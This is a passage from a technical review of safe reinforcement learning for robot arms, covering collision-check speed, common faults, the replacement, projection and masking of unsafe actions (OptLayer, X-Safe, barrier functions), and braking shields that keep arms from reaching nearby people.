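Speed used to be a good reason for testing only the target. The most widely used collision library is FCL, the default in the planning software MoveIt. Jiang and colleagues timed FCL with meshes on a laptop processor. Huang and colleagues compared FCL with their own software, which uses processor instructions to handle eight configurations at once. In *cuRoboV2-Fast*, Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026) ran their checks on an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics processor (GPU).

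| Source | What the software checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One Panda arm, 50 obstacles, one configuration | 34 µs |
| Jiang and colleagues | One UR5 arm, 120 obstacles, one configuration | 257 µs |
| Huang and colleagues | Four Panda arms, one configuration | 207 µs with FCL, 15 µs with their software |
| Huang and colleagues | Four Panda arms, one whole motion | 4,837 µs with FCL, 33 µs with their software |
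| Sundaralingam and colleagues | 972 configurations of one arm, obstacles and own links | 14 µs for all of them |

The scenes differ too much to compare timings between the papers, but collision checking takes only a small part of an RL step. Even with FCL, at 34 microseconds per configuration, checking 21 configurations against 50 obstacles takes about 0.7 milliseconds of a 200-millisecond step. For an arm at a workbench, there is now little reason to leave the path unchecked.

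On the GPU, a check averages about 14 nanoseconds per configuration, but only in large batches. Huang and colleagues note that a planner running on the main processor loses much of this speedup to transferring data to and from the GPU. Batches suit methods such as *X-Safe*, which tests 1,024 random configurations at once around the current one. *RoboGPU* (2026) proposes adding a dedicated circuit to the GPU that would process collision queries 13.3 times faster than ordinary GPU code.

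Neural networks can also predict collisions. The network that Jiang and colleagues trained takes about 2 microseconds per pair of objects and recognises around 97% of collisions. Because missing about 3% is too many for a safety check, they still use an exact test to detect collisions and use the predictions only to choose which pairs to test first. The program can stop at the first collision it finds, so this ordering cuts the average checking time by 24% with 50 obstacles.

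### Actions that arrive while the arm is moving

The samples must lie on the path the arm will actually take. From a standstill, a planner can move all the joints in proportion, which gives a straight line in configuration space. But the policy normally issues a new action before the last one has ended, and a moving joint can't change direction instantly. If a joint is turning at 1 radian per second away from its new target and decelerates at 5 radians per second squared, it travels another 0.1 radians the wrong way before it reverses. A point on the arm 80 cm from the joint then moves 8 cm outside the straight line between the current angles and the target.

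The check therefore needs the timed curve from the trajectory planner, starting from the measured angles, speeds and accelerations. Covic and Lacevic check such curves for motions that can change up to 1,000 times a second. Their program measures the clearance at the start of the curve and accepts every following point for which the bound $L$ stays below this clearance. At the last accepted point, it estimates a new clearance and continues from there. The estimate takes little computation because the program reuses planes it has placed between each link and each obstacle instead of measuring every distance again. Feng and colleagues' method also handles curves, since it takes the highest joint speeds from the curve.

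In Thumm and Althoff's shield, braking adds no new curve, because the *failsafe trajectory* (the braking motion that ends in a full stop) follows the same path as the *intended trajectory* (the timed motion towards the policy's target). If $p(s)$ is the path and $s$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the arm's configuration at time $t$ is

$$q(t) = p(s(t)) .$$

Braking along the path changes only how fast $s$ grows. The distances to the table and between the arm's own links depend only on $p(s)$, so one collision check of the path covers every possible stop along it. The emergency stop of Covic and Lacevic has no fixed end position and can leave the path, so it needs its own collision check. If that check fails, the arm can still use the stopping motion from the previous round.

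If the shield rejects the trajectory to a new target because of a person, Thumm and Althoff let the arm brake along its old path while the planner computes a fresh trajectory to the same target from the arm's next state. The fresh trajectory starts at different angles and speeds, so it follows a different curve from the one that the outer loop could have checked at the start of the RL step. A program that checks whole paths should therefore repeat the check for each fresh trajectory. The checks described above are fast enough for this.

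Path-following also depends on the arm actually staying on the path. Thumm and Althoff allow the failsafe trajectory to use the highest acceleration the manufacturer permits, and an arm probably deviates most from its commanded motion when it brakes that hard. A margin based on tracking error measured during normal work may therefore be too small for an emergency stop.

### Common faults and their symptoms

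Omitting geometry from the check is probably the easiest mistake to make. If the robot picks up a 30 cm rod but the program still checks an empty gripper, the rod can hit the table edge even though every check passes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, observe that controllers usually assume a fixed tool, which can lead to collisions or excessive caution. The fix is to attach the object's shape to the gripper when the robot grasps it and remove it on release. *ScheduleGen* (2026) does this with extra spheres. Huang and colleagues' software lets users attach objects without recompiling it, and also accepts a list of permitted contacts. Without such a list, the check treats the object to be grasped as an obstacle, and the gripper never closes on it.

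Too large a margin produces similar symptoms. If a block 3 cm high lies on the table and the margin is 4 cm, the fingertips can't reach it. The arm hovers above the block, the success rate for low goals stays at zero however long training lasts, and rejected actions accumulate near the goal. The margin is the cause, though it is easy to blame the policy. Checking the goal configuration before training reveals the problem, provided that the check uses the same margin as the one on actions. Too large a margin can also block safe motions through narrow openings. In Feng and colleagues' tighter window scene, the method rejected 12 of the 32 motions without contact, compared with none of 40 in open space.

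The margin has to cover the error in the obstacle's position, the tracking error and the gaps between samples:

$$m \ge e_{\text{obstacle}} + e_{\text{tracking}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L .$$

With errors of 10 mm and 5 mm and up to 40 mm of movement between samples, the margin is 35 mm. Halving the distance between samples reduces it to 25 mm, which puts the 30 mm block within reach again and costs much less than buying better cameras.

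The list of skipped pairs can be too short or too long. If neighbouring links are missing from it, every configuration fails, including the starting one, so users notice the mistake quickly. Klein-Seetharaman and Rakita found a milder case, in which MoveIt wasted time testing two links of a robot hand that could never meet. The dangerous mistake is to skip a pair that can collide. If two links touch in one of every 100,000 random configurations, a run of 100,000 samples has a 37% chance of including no such collision, and the tool then lists the pair as harmless. The arm can later hit itself in an unusual posture that passes the check, and a policy that explores at random is quite likely to reach such postures.

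Coarse shapes add to the problem. If the spheres around two links are so large that they always overlap, the tool can treat the links as permanently touching and skip the pair, even though the links themselves can move apart and collide. Klein-Seetharaman and Rakita inspected the resulting lists by eye and found that fewer than half of the pairs were classified correctly with one sphere per link, while all of them were correct with a convex hull around each link.

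Errors in the perceived position of obstacles tend to show up as repeated contacts on the same side. A camera that is one degree out of alignment shifts an object one metre away by 17 mm, which is most of a 2 cm margin. Map resolution also limits accuracy. Sundaralingam and colleagues' real robot, for example, checks collisions on a map made of 20 mm cubes. A camera also can't see behind things, and a program that treats unseen space as empty will send the elbow into it. People can also move obstacles that the program treats as fixed. If someone pushes a box 10 cm towards the robot and the program still has the old position, the check will approve motions into the box, so the program should measure such objects again at least once per RL step.

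## Choosing a safe action when the proposed one fails the check

When the outer-loop check rejects an action, the program has to find another one before the arm can move. Krasowski and colleagues classify the methods for this as action replacement, action projection and action masking.

*Action replacement* executes a different safe action in place of the unsafe one. The substitute is either random or fixed in advance, such as an order to stop. If $\varphi(s,a)$ is the safety test, which returns 1 for a verified action, the robot executes

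$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\psi(s)$ is any rule that returns a safe action. It depends only on the state, so the substitute may have nothing to do with what the policy proposed.

*Action projection* executes the safe action closest to the unsafe one:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a} \ \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1 .$$

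*Action masking* keeps the policy from proposing an unsafe action at all. A function $\eta(s)$ first computes a set of safe actions $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)$, and the policy then chooses from that set:

$$a \sim \pi(a \mid \eta(s), s) \in \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) .$$

With a short list of separate actions, the program sets the probability of every unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest. With continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range of each action to fit the safe range. If the full range runs from $l$ to $u$ and the safe range from $l_\varphi$ to $u_\varphi$, the robot executes

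$$\tilde a = l_\varphi + \frac{u_\varphi - l_\varphi}{u - l} \, (a - l) .$$

Their version requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full one.

### What each method does to the executed actions

Suppose a joint accepts actions between −1 and 1, and any action above 0.2 would push the gripper into the table. The safe range is −1 to 0.2, but the mask can only allow the largest safe range centred on zero, −0.2 to 0.2, which excludes two thirds of the safe actions.

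| Method | Policy proposes 0.5 (unsafe) | Policy proposes 0.1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | anything from −1 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Replacement with a stop | 0 | 0.1 |
| Projection | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Masking | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Masking changes safe actions too. The other methods leave them alone.

When the policy is uncertain, half of its probability may lie above 0.2. Random replacement spreads that half evenly over the safe range, so the robot explores more and makes less use of what it has learned. Replacement with a stop puts it all on one action, and the arm stands still in about half of the steps. Projection puts it all on 0.2, the last action before a collision. Masking keeps the shape of the policy's distribution and compresses it into the safe range.

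The pile-up at the edge of the safe set is a problem because, as Krasowski and colleagues found, a robot sent there often has few safe actions left in the next step. They also found that several unsafe proposals in a row can quickly make the set very small. With replacement and projection, the executed actions also no longer follow the policy's distribution, which can disrupt on-policy learning.

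### Drawing random actions until one passes

For the random replacement in human-robot gym, Thumm and colleagues sample uniformly from the whole action space until an action passes the collision check. This requires only the check, not a description of the set of safe actions, which has a complicated shape for an arm among obstacles. Every safe action is equally likely to be executed.

The cost depends on the fraction $p$ of actions that are safe. The expected number of draws is $1/p$, and the probability that $M$ draws all fail is

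$$(1-p)^M .$$

| Safe fraction $p$ | Expected draws | Chance that 20 draws all fail | Draws needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.0001% | 7 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.2% | 21 |
| 5% | 20 | 36% | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 82% | 459 |

In the 5% row, finding a safe action takes twenty draws on average, but more than a third of the time none of the first twenty draws is safe.

Above a flat table, perhaps half of all actions are safe, so sampling one takes very little time. Far fewer are safe when the gripper is deep inside a bin. If each of six joints can safely use half of its range, independently of the others, only one action in 64 passes, and 20 draws all fail 73% of the time. Checking a path takes about 0.7 milliseconds, according to the earlier estimate for 21 configurations with the FCL library, so 90 draws take 63 milliseconds, almost a third of a 200-millisecond RL step. The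 459 draws in the last row would take longer than the step. Checking all the candidates together on a GPU avoids most of this delay.

A smaller limit on joint changes also raises the fraction of actions that are safe, because an arm at rest with some clearance can always make a tiny movement safely. Allowing larger actions can make the arm faster, but more sampled actions will fail the check in tight spaces.

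The loop that Thumm and colleagues describe ends only when it finds a safe action, and sometimes there is none. If someone pushes a box to within the safety margin of a stationary arm, the arm's current configuration fails the check, and so does every configuration near it. A simulator would then hang, and a real arm would never receive its next command. The program therefore needs a limit on the number of actions it samples, set from the time available, and a neutral action to use when it reaches that limit.

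The neutral action for an arm at rest can be a command to hold its position. If a moving arm is given its current joint angles as the target, the joints overshoot and come back, and the program has not checked that motion. It is safer to let the arm finish a motion that has already passed the check. In Thumm and Althoff's set-up, every planned motion ends in a standstill, so the arm can follow its previous path to the end without a new check, provided the program checked the whole path and the obstacles have not moved.

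A neutral action that always stops the arm can leave it stuck. After training, a policy usually runs without random exploration, so it proposes the same action whenever it receives the same observation. If that action fails the check, the arm stops, the observation stays the same, and the policy proposes the failed action again. Episodes then time out one after another with the arm motionless beside an obstacle. Drawing replacement actions at random gets the arm moving again. If each draw has a $p$ = 5% chance of passing the check, the chance that 20 draws per step find no safe action for five steps in a row is about 0.6%.

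**Sampling near the original action.** Uniform sampling doesn't take the task into account. Suppose the gripper is 2 centimetres from its goal and the policy proposes a small movement that would graze the table. The substitute is drawn from the full range of all six joints, and in 98% of draws at least one joint moves by more than half of its maximum, so the arm swings away from the goal and has to come back.

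In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead sample a set number of new actions near the rejected one. Their program tests these and executes the safe one closest to the original. If none is safe, it uses a failsafe action, which always exists because every plan ends in braking. They tested the method on a cart with a pole, a car and a quadrotor, with stationary obstacles.

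This is a rough form of projection that works with any safety test. It gets rougher as the number of joints grows, because in six dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest random candidate takes $2^6 = 64$ times as many candidates. It also fails when the proposed action lies well inside the unsafe region, since all its neighbours are unsafe. The obvious remedy is to widen the search in stages and, if that fails, sample uniformly before stopping.

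There is some evidence that the choice of substitute action matters, but it is mixed. Krasowski and colleagues cite work on energy management by Ceusters and colleagues in which a fixed failsafe action led to better performance than random sampling. They also cite Fisac and colleagues, who argue for the action that takes the system furthest from danger and say that this performs better than projection in uncertain real environments. Neither result comes from a robot arm.

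### Executing the closest safe action

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, used projection to train a real UR5, a six-joint industrial arm. They added a layer after the policy network that takes the proposed change in joint angles $\tilde a$ and solves

$$\min_{x} \ \tfrac{1}{2} \| x - \tilde a \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G x \le h .$$

Each row of the matrix $G$ and the vector $h$ expresses one limit on the action $x$. This problem has a squared objective and linear limits, so it is a *quadratic program*, which standard methods solve quickly.

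Limits on joint angles and speeds are already linear. For collisions, Pham and colleagues find the closest points between a link and an obstacle, which are a distance $d$ apart, and limit how fast that distance may shrink:

$$\dot d \ \ge \ -\xi \, \frac{d - d_m}{d_M - d_m} .$$

The limit applies once $d$ falls below $d_M$. The link may approach at up to $\xi$ at $d_M$, may not approach at $d_m$, and must move away if it is any closer. With $d_M$ at 10 cm, $d_m$ at 2 cm and $\xi$ at 0.4 metres per second, a link 6 cm from a wall may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second. For a given configuration, $\dot d$ depends linearly on the joint speeds, so this limit also becomes a row of $G$.

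A small example shows what the layer does. Take RL steps of 0.1 seconds, so the link 6 cm from the wall may come 2 cm closer in one step. Turning the shoulder moves the closest point towards the wall by 0.8 metres per radian, and turning the elbow moves it by 0.4. The policy proposes 0.1 radians for both, an approach of 12 cm. If only one limit $g \cdot x \le h$ is broken, the closest permitted action is

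$$x = \tilde a - \frac{g \cdot \tilde a - h}{\|g\|^2} \, g = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{0.12 - 0.02}{0.8} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Projection changes the direction of the movement as well as its size, so an arm can slide past an obstacle where stopping would leave it stuck. For example, the shoulder might stop while the elbow turns half as far as the policy proposed.

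Pham and colleagues used 36 joint limits and 20 collision limits, and the layer added about 4 milliseconds to each step. In 7,000 simulated episodes the arm never collided. Without the layer, the policy learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions effectively, despite a penalty for them. In a simpler two-joint simulation, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle with a small penalty, and with a very large one it learned to stay near its starting position. The real arm then learned a simplified task from scratch next to a cake and did not touch the cake in six hours. The arm also moved away when somebody brought an obstacle close to it.

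OptLayer does not guarantee safety, although six hours without an accident is impressive for 2017. Its linear limits describe the arm at the start of the step, but the closest points and the effect of each joint change as the arm moves. The limits also cover only the pairs of objects that someone listed. When obstacles close in from two sides, the limits can contradict each other, leaving no permitted action. OptLayer always runs ten rounds of its solver and outputs the final value, so it would then presumably output an action that breaks a limit.

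Krasowski and colleagues also found that small numerical errors sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable, so they had to keep a failsafe controller or an earlier solution as a backup. They advise against projection unless a suitable set of constraints already exists.

### Barrier functions and the proof they need

OptLayer's collision limit has the form of a *control barrier function*, the most common tool for action projection. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive wherever the robot counts as safe. Here $h$ would be $d - d_m$. The safety filter then permits only commands $u$ that keep $h$ from falling too fast:

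$$\dot h(x,u) \ \ge \ -\alpha(h(x)) ,$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there. OptLayer's limit is the case $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with $\gamma = \xi/(d_M - d_m)$, or 5 per second with the numbers above. The version of the inequality that Krasowski and colleagues print lacks the minus sign, and anyone who copied it would get a robot that must keep retreating from every obstacle.

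If the robot always obeys the inequality, it never leaves the safe set. But as Kim (2026) points out in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a function that describes the safe region is only a *candidate* barrier function until someone has shown that, in every state of the safe set, at least one command within the motors' limits satisfies the inequality. Without that proof, the argument is circular, because it assumes that a safe controller exists when that is what it is supposed to establish.

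An arm at speed shows what can go wrong. Suppose a gripper 80 cm from a joint is moving at 1.6 metres per second and can decelerate at 4 metres per second squared. It needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.6^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.32 \ \text{m}$$

to stop. A limit that only takes effect 10 cm from the wall comes too late, and no permitted command can prevent the collision. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier function here. One repair is to let $h$ depend on speed too, so that the safe set contains only states from which the arm can still stop. Another is to choose a smaller $\gamma$ and apply the limit everywhere. A robot that approaches as fast as the limit allows, at speed $v = \gamma h$, has to decelerate at $\gamma v$, so $\gamma$ can be at most 4/1.6 = 2.5 per second. The gripper then has to start slowing down 64 cm from the edge, twice its real stopping distance. That is the price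 of the simpler formula.

Kim compared two filters in simulations of a disc-shaped robot among ten obstacles. When the robot had inertia and the filter only required the next predicted position to be safe, the robot collided in 87–93% of trials. A barrier function with cautious settings prevented all collisions, but more aggressive settings led to collisions in up to 82% of trials. Neither filter produced collisions for robots without inertia, including a three-joint arm whose joints reach any commanded speed instantly. Such robots can always stop immediately, so any sensible rule keeps them away from a fixed obstacle.

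This also helps explain OptLayer's clean record. A slow industrial arm with a good joint controller behaves much like a robot without inertia, and a candidate barrier function probably does little harm around a table. People are harder to avoid because they move, so the distance can shrink even when the robot stands still. The inequality may then require the arm to retreat as fast as a hand approaches, which an arm with its elbow against a wall can't do. In Kim's simulation of a robot crossing a crowd of 20 moving obstacles, a barrier-function filter reduced collisions from 19.4% of episodes to 10.8%. That reduction is useful if collisions are acceptable, but 10.8% is far too high for a robot that could injure someone.

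### Restricting the policy to safe actions

Masking avoids having to correct an action after the agent proposes it, but it requires knowing all or a large part of the set of safe actions, while replacement requires finding only one safe action.

The main drawback of shrinking every action to a box around the centre is the waste seen in the one-joint example. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, allow safe sets of any convex shape. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Their *ray mask* draws a line from the centre $c$ of the safe set through the proposed action $a$ and moves the action along it:

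$$a^{r} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)} \, (a - c) ,$$

where $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set in that direction, and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ the distance to the edge of the full action space.

In the one-joint example, the safe range runs from −1 to 0.2, so its centre is −0.4. The proposal 0.5 is 0.9 from the centre. In that direction, the safe edge is 0.6 from the centre and the outer edge is 1.4 away, so the mask returns −0.4 + (0.6/1.4) × 0.9 ≈ −0.01. The mask also changes the safe proposal 0.1, to −0.19. The policy can now reach every safe action, and only proposals at the edge of the full range map to the edge of the safe range. Each proposal also corresponds to exactly one executed action, so the usual policy-gradient update needs no extra correction term.

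Stolz and colleagues tried two other masks. The *generator mask* describes the safe set as a stretched and flattened cube and lets the policy choose a point in the cube. The *distributional mask* sets the policy's probability to zero outside the safe set, as masks for discrete actions do. Drawing each action then takes a random walk of $N^3$ steps for $N$ action dimensions, or 216 steps for a six-joint arm. Policies trained with any of the three masks learned faster than with ordinary PPO and ended with higher rewards, and the ray and generator masks did best.

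Stolz and colleagues used four test tasks: a simple reach-and-avoid problem, two with quadrotors and one with a walking robot. They chose these because the permitted actions were easy to compute, which would not have been true for an arm among obstacles. If a post stands in front of the arm, the arm can pass it on the left or on the right, but the average of those two actions would hit the post. The set of safe actions is therefore not convex, and the mask can use only a convex part of it.

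ATACOM restricts the directions in which the robot can move. Puze Liu and colleagues (2022) apply it to arms and mobile robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*. The method adds a variable to each limit that measures the remaining room, so "at least 10 cm away" becomes the equation "distance minus remaining room equals 10 cm". Together, the joint angles and these variables form a point on a curved surface. The policy chooses a direction along the surface, and a correction pulls the robot back if it drifts off.

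ATACOM represents people with distance fields, functions that give the distance from any point in space to the nearest part of the body. It still violates its constraints slightly, because a robot that moves in finite steps along a curved surface always drifts off it a little, and errors in the distance field add to the drift. A safety margin can cover these errors if they have a known upper limit. Without a known limit, ATACOM can't replace a shield when the robot works near a person.

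### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues ran the only broad comparison of replacement, projection and masking. They tested the methods on two tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and flying a simulated quadrotor in a vertical plane. They used five algorithm variants (SAC, TD3, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions), with ten random seeds for each. All methods used the same set of safe states, so they differed in how they changed the action.

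None of the protected robots violated a safety limit, while the unprotected ones kept doing so even after their training levelled off. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Krasowski and colleagues report that masking also intervened more than random replacement, but they measured masking by how much the safe set shrank, so the two figures are hard to compare. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor, where the requirement for a centred box probably limited its performance.

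The comparison did not include a robot arm, so it is only a limited guide to choosing a replacement rule for one. The pendulum has one action dimension and the quadrotor two. Krasowski and colleagues could also calculate the safe set explicitly, which isn't possible for an arm in a cluttered workspace. A random substitute is never very far from the original action in one or two dimensions, but it usually is in six or seven. The researchers call for tests on more complex tasks and say that the importance of the replacement rule remains unclear.

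For an arm learning above an open table, random replacement with a draw limit still seems a sensible default. It is simple, a high fraction of actions are safe, and an occasional detour matters little. It is less well suited to an arm working inside a bin, where few random actions pass the check and most of those lead away from the task.

### X-Safe: masking on a real arm

*X-Safe* (2026) brings ray masking to robot arms and solves the problem of the missing safe set by sampling. For each action, the program builds a *polytope*, a convex region with flat faces, in the space of joint angles:

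1. Start with a box around the current configuration, as wide as the largest joint change allowed in one step.
2. Draw 1,024 random configurations inside it, add a few around the current and the proposed configuration, and check them all for collisions.
3. If few enough collide, accept the region.
4. Otherwise, search back from the colliding points towards the current configuration until the arm is free, and cut off everything beyond with a flat plane.
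5. Repeat with new samples, up to 12 times.
6. If the region passes, apply the ray mask with the current configuration as the centre. If it never passes, move towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region.

Because the region is convex, the straight path to any configuration inside it also stays inside. The program therefore tests the neighbourhood of the whole movement, not just the target.

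The guarantee is probabilistic. With the chosen settings, the probability that more than 2% of an accepted region leads to a collision should be at most 0.5%. There are two reasons for caution. The formula for the required number of samples,

$$M \ge \frac{2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon \tau^2} ,$$

gives about 2,120 for $\delta = 0.005$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.5$ if the logarithm is the natural one, about twice the 1,024 used. The guarantee also concerns the volume of the region, so it carries over to the executed action only if that action is as good as a random pick from the region. *X-Safe* acknowledges this assumption and calls it reasonable. A policy that keeps heading for the same obstacle would strain it, although the extra samples around the proposed action should help.

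In the main test, a policy learned from demonstrations controlled a simulated Panda arm that had to move a can from a cluttered bin to another. *X-Safe* compares its method with RAIL, an earlier safeguard that corrects actions using a simplified model of the arm and an optimisation problem.

| | Success rate | Time steps in collision | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps |
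| Policy with RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps |
| Policy with X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 steps |

The paper's text gives the last collision rate as 0.02%. Over 200 episodes, the two figures correspond to roughly 85 and 40 time steps in collision, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Both rates are far below the 2% expected from the guarantee in *X-Safe*.

X-Safe changed 54.2% of actions and RAIL only 22.5%, yet X-Safe reduced the policy's success rate much less. Krasowski and colleagues had found that fewer interventions often went with higher rewards, but the number of interventions is evidently a poor measure of lost performance when the methods differ this much. A mask shortens many harmless movements slightly and mostly slows the arm near obstacles, whereas a few large corrections can make an attempt fail.

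The arm used the fallback in step 6 in only 4% of time steps, but replacing it with a plain stop lowered the success rate from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck close to obstacles. This is the trap described above for neutral actions, and it suggests that even a rarely used neutral action should move the arm into more open space when it can do so safely.

On a real xArm7, a seven-joint arm, a camera-based policy put an object into a bin in 64% of 25 runs. When an obstacle absent from its training was placed across its usual path, the success rate fell to 52% and the arm hit something in every run. With X-Safe, the arm succeeded in 44% of runs and hit nothing. That is only two fewer successes in 25 runs, too small a difference to show much about how X-Safe affects the success rate. Successful runs did take longer, averaging 97 seconds instead of 54. Most of the failures happened because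 the policy kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback kept moving it away.

In 20 further runs, the program estimated the obstacle's position from camera images and enlarged the modelled obstacle by 2 millimetres to cover calibration error. The arm again hit nothing, nor did it collide when a person deliberately steered it towards obstacles with a hand controller. However, 45 autonomous runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6% per run, so the hardware tests support the guarantee but don't prove it.

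*X-Safe* added its safeguard after the policies were trained, so their training did not include its corrections. According to the paper, training with the safeguard in place should recover some of the lost task success. It would still not extend the guarantee to moving people, because a hand moving at 2 metres per second crosses the 2-millimetre allowance around the obstacle in one millisecond.

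## Stopping the robot before a person can reach it

Thumm and Althoff use an inner-loop shield that runs every 4 milliseconds and enforces speed and separation monitoring. It lets the arm take its next small step only if the arm could still stop completely before anyone could touch it.

### One cycle of the shield

The shield joins one time step of the intended trajectory, the motion towards the policy's target, to a complete failsafe trajectory, which brakes to a full stop. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff call the result the *shielded trajectory*:

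$$\chi_S(t) = \begin{cases} \chi_I(t) & t_0 \le t \le t_1 \\ \chi_F(t) & t_1 \le t \le t_S , \end{cases}$$

where $\chi_I$ is the intended trajectory, $\chi_F$ the failsafe trajectory and $t_S$ the moment the arm comes to rest. Later papers use the name "monitored trajectory" for the same thing.

While the arm is moving from time $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$, the shield prepares the following step:

1. If the policy has issued a new target, plan an intended trajectory to it from the state the arm will have at $t_{k+1}$. Otherwise keep the existing one.
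2. Take the piece of the intended trajectory from $t_{k+1}$ to $t_{k+2}$ and append a failsafe trajectory that starts at $t_{k+2}$.
3. Compute the space that every robot link will pass through until the arm has stopped.
4. Compute the space that every part of the person's body could occupy in the same period.
5. Test whether the two overlap.
6. If they don't, execute the new piece at $t_{k+1}$ and store the braking motion behind it. If they do, follow the braking motion stored at the last successful test.

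The spaces in steps 3 and 4 are *reachable occupancies*: everything a link or body part could occupy during a given time interval. The test compares them one short interval at a time. If the shielded trajectory lasts $S$ time steps, it passes when

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{robot}}([t_{i-1}, t_i]) \, \cap \, \mathcal{O}_{\text{person}}([t_{i-1}, t_i]) = \varnothing \qquad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, S .$$

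Checking each short time interval separately makes the test less restrictive. The gripper may cross a spot in the next 20 milliseconds if no hand could get there in less than 100. A test that compared all the space the robot and the person could each occupy over the whole period would find an overlap and stop the arm unnecessarily.

The robot and the person are both modelled as capsules, so each comparison uses the same segment-to-segment distance calculation as for the arm's own links. A moving link needs a slightly thicker capsule because its points do not travel in straight lines. If a point's acceleration never exceeds $a$, it deviates from a straight line by at most $a (\Delta t)^2 / 8$ during a time step $\Delta t$. At 10 metres per second squared and 4 milliseconds, this is 0.02 millimetres.

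Each safety check takes 0.5 milliseconds on average, but some may take longer than the 4 milliseconds available. The controller can handle a late result safely by treating the check as failed and following the stored braking motion.

### Why the arm always has a way to stop

The safety proof uses induction over time steps to show that at every time $t_k$, the shield has a verified motion that starts at $t_k$ and brings the robot to a standstill.

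The arm starts at rest, and its verified motion is to stay there. Suppose the claim is true at $t_k$. While the arm executes the first 4 milliseconds of the motion it holds, the shield tests a new shielded trajectory that starts at $t_{k+1}$. If the test succeeds, the new trajectory replaces the old motion. If the test fails, the arm keeps the remainder of the old motion, which the earlier test covered up to the standstill. Either way, the claim is true at $t_{k+1}$, and so at every later step.

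The shield's earlier check of the braking motion stays valid as the person moves, because it allowed for every place the person could be at every moment until the arm stopped. This holds as long as the person stays within the assumed speed limit and the sensor error stays within its assumed bound. A newer measurement can only narrow the region where the person could be.

The safety proof does not depend on the policy. Even an untrained, badly trained or broken policy can do no worse than propose motions that the shield rejects, so the same proof holds throughout training and deployment.

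The proof does require a state in which the robot can safely remain forever. For an arm on a workbench, standing still is such a state, unless something is flying at the arm. That case comes up again with learned alternatives to braking.

### Five time steps

Thumm and Althoff illustrate the procedure with a short sequence in which two tests fail. The policy changes its target partway through.

| Interval | What the arm does | What the shield tests meanwhile | Result |
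|---|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ to $t_1$ | Moves towards the first target | A step from $t_1$, then braking from $t_2$ | Fails |
| $t_1$ to $t_2$ | Brakes, using the motion verified before $t_0$ | A step from $t_2$, then braking from $t_3$ | Passes |
| $t_2$ to $t_3$ | Moves towards the first target again | A step from $t_3$ towards the new target, then braking from $t_4$ | Fails |
| $t_3$ to $t_4$ | Brakes, using the motion that passed one interval earlier | A step from $t_4$ towards the new target, then braking from $t_5$ | Passes |
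| $t_4$ to $t_5$ | Moves towards the new target | The next step | |

At $t_3$ the policy has already selected the new target, but the arm brakes on its way to the old one because the shield has verified only that stop. The new target takes effect one step later.

A single failed test slows the arm so little that a bystander would hardly notice. With the limits in Thumm and Althoff's simulation, 4 milliseconds of braking slow a joint by about 0.003 radians per second, when it may be turning at 2 radians per second, because the deceleration has to build up gradually. The arm stops completely only if the tests keep failing.

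### Where the person could be

Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, describe the software that calculates human occupancy. It starts from measured positions of joints such as the wrists, elbows and shoulders. In the simplest model, the region around a joint is a ball that grows steadily, and its radius after time $t$ is

$$r(t) = r_{\text{body}} + \delta + v_{\max} \, t .$$

Here $r_{\text{body}}$ is the thickness of the body part, $\delta$ is the largest measurement error and $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit. The time $t$ is counted from when the sensor takes its measurement, so it includes the delay before the data arrive. An upper arm or forearm is modeled as the capsule-like region that contains the balls at both of its ends.

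The set-up used a motion-capture system with an assumed error of 4 millimetres and a delay of 10 milliseconds. The hand was modelled as a ball with a radius of 20.5 centimetres, big enough to contain outstretched fingers. If the hand moves at 2 metres per second, the ball must grow to a radius of 40.9 centimetres within a tenth of a second to cover everywhere the hand could be.

If the sensors also deliver velocities, a second model can limit the acceleration. The centre of the ball then moves with the hand's measured velocity, and the radius becomes

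$$r(t) = r_{\text{body}} + \delta + \delta_v \, t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\max} t^2 ,$$

with $\delta_v$ the error in the velocity, 0.04 metres per second in these experiments, and $a_{\max}$ set to 50 metres per second squared for hands and arms. Suppose a hand is pulling back from the robot at 1 metre per second. After 50 milliseconds, the speed model allows it to be 10.4 centimetres closer to the robot than before, since it ignores which way the hand was going. The acceleration model allows only 1.9 centimetres.

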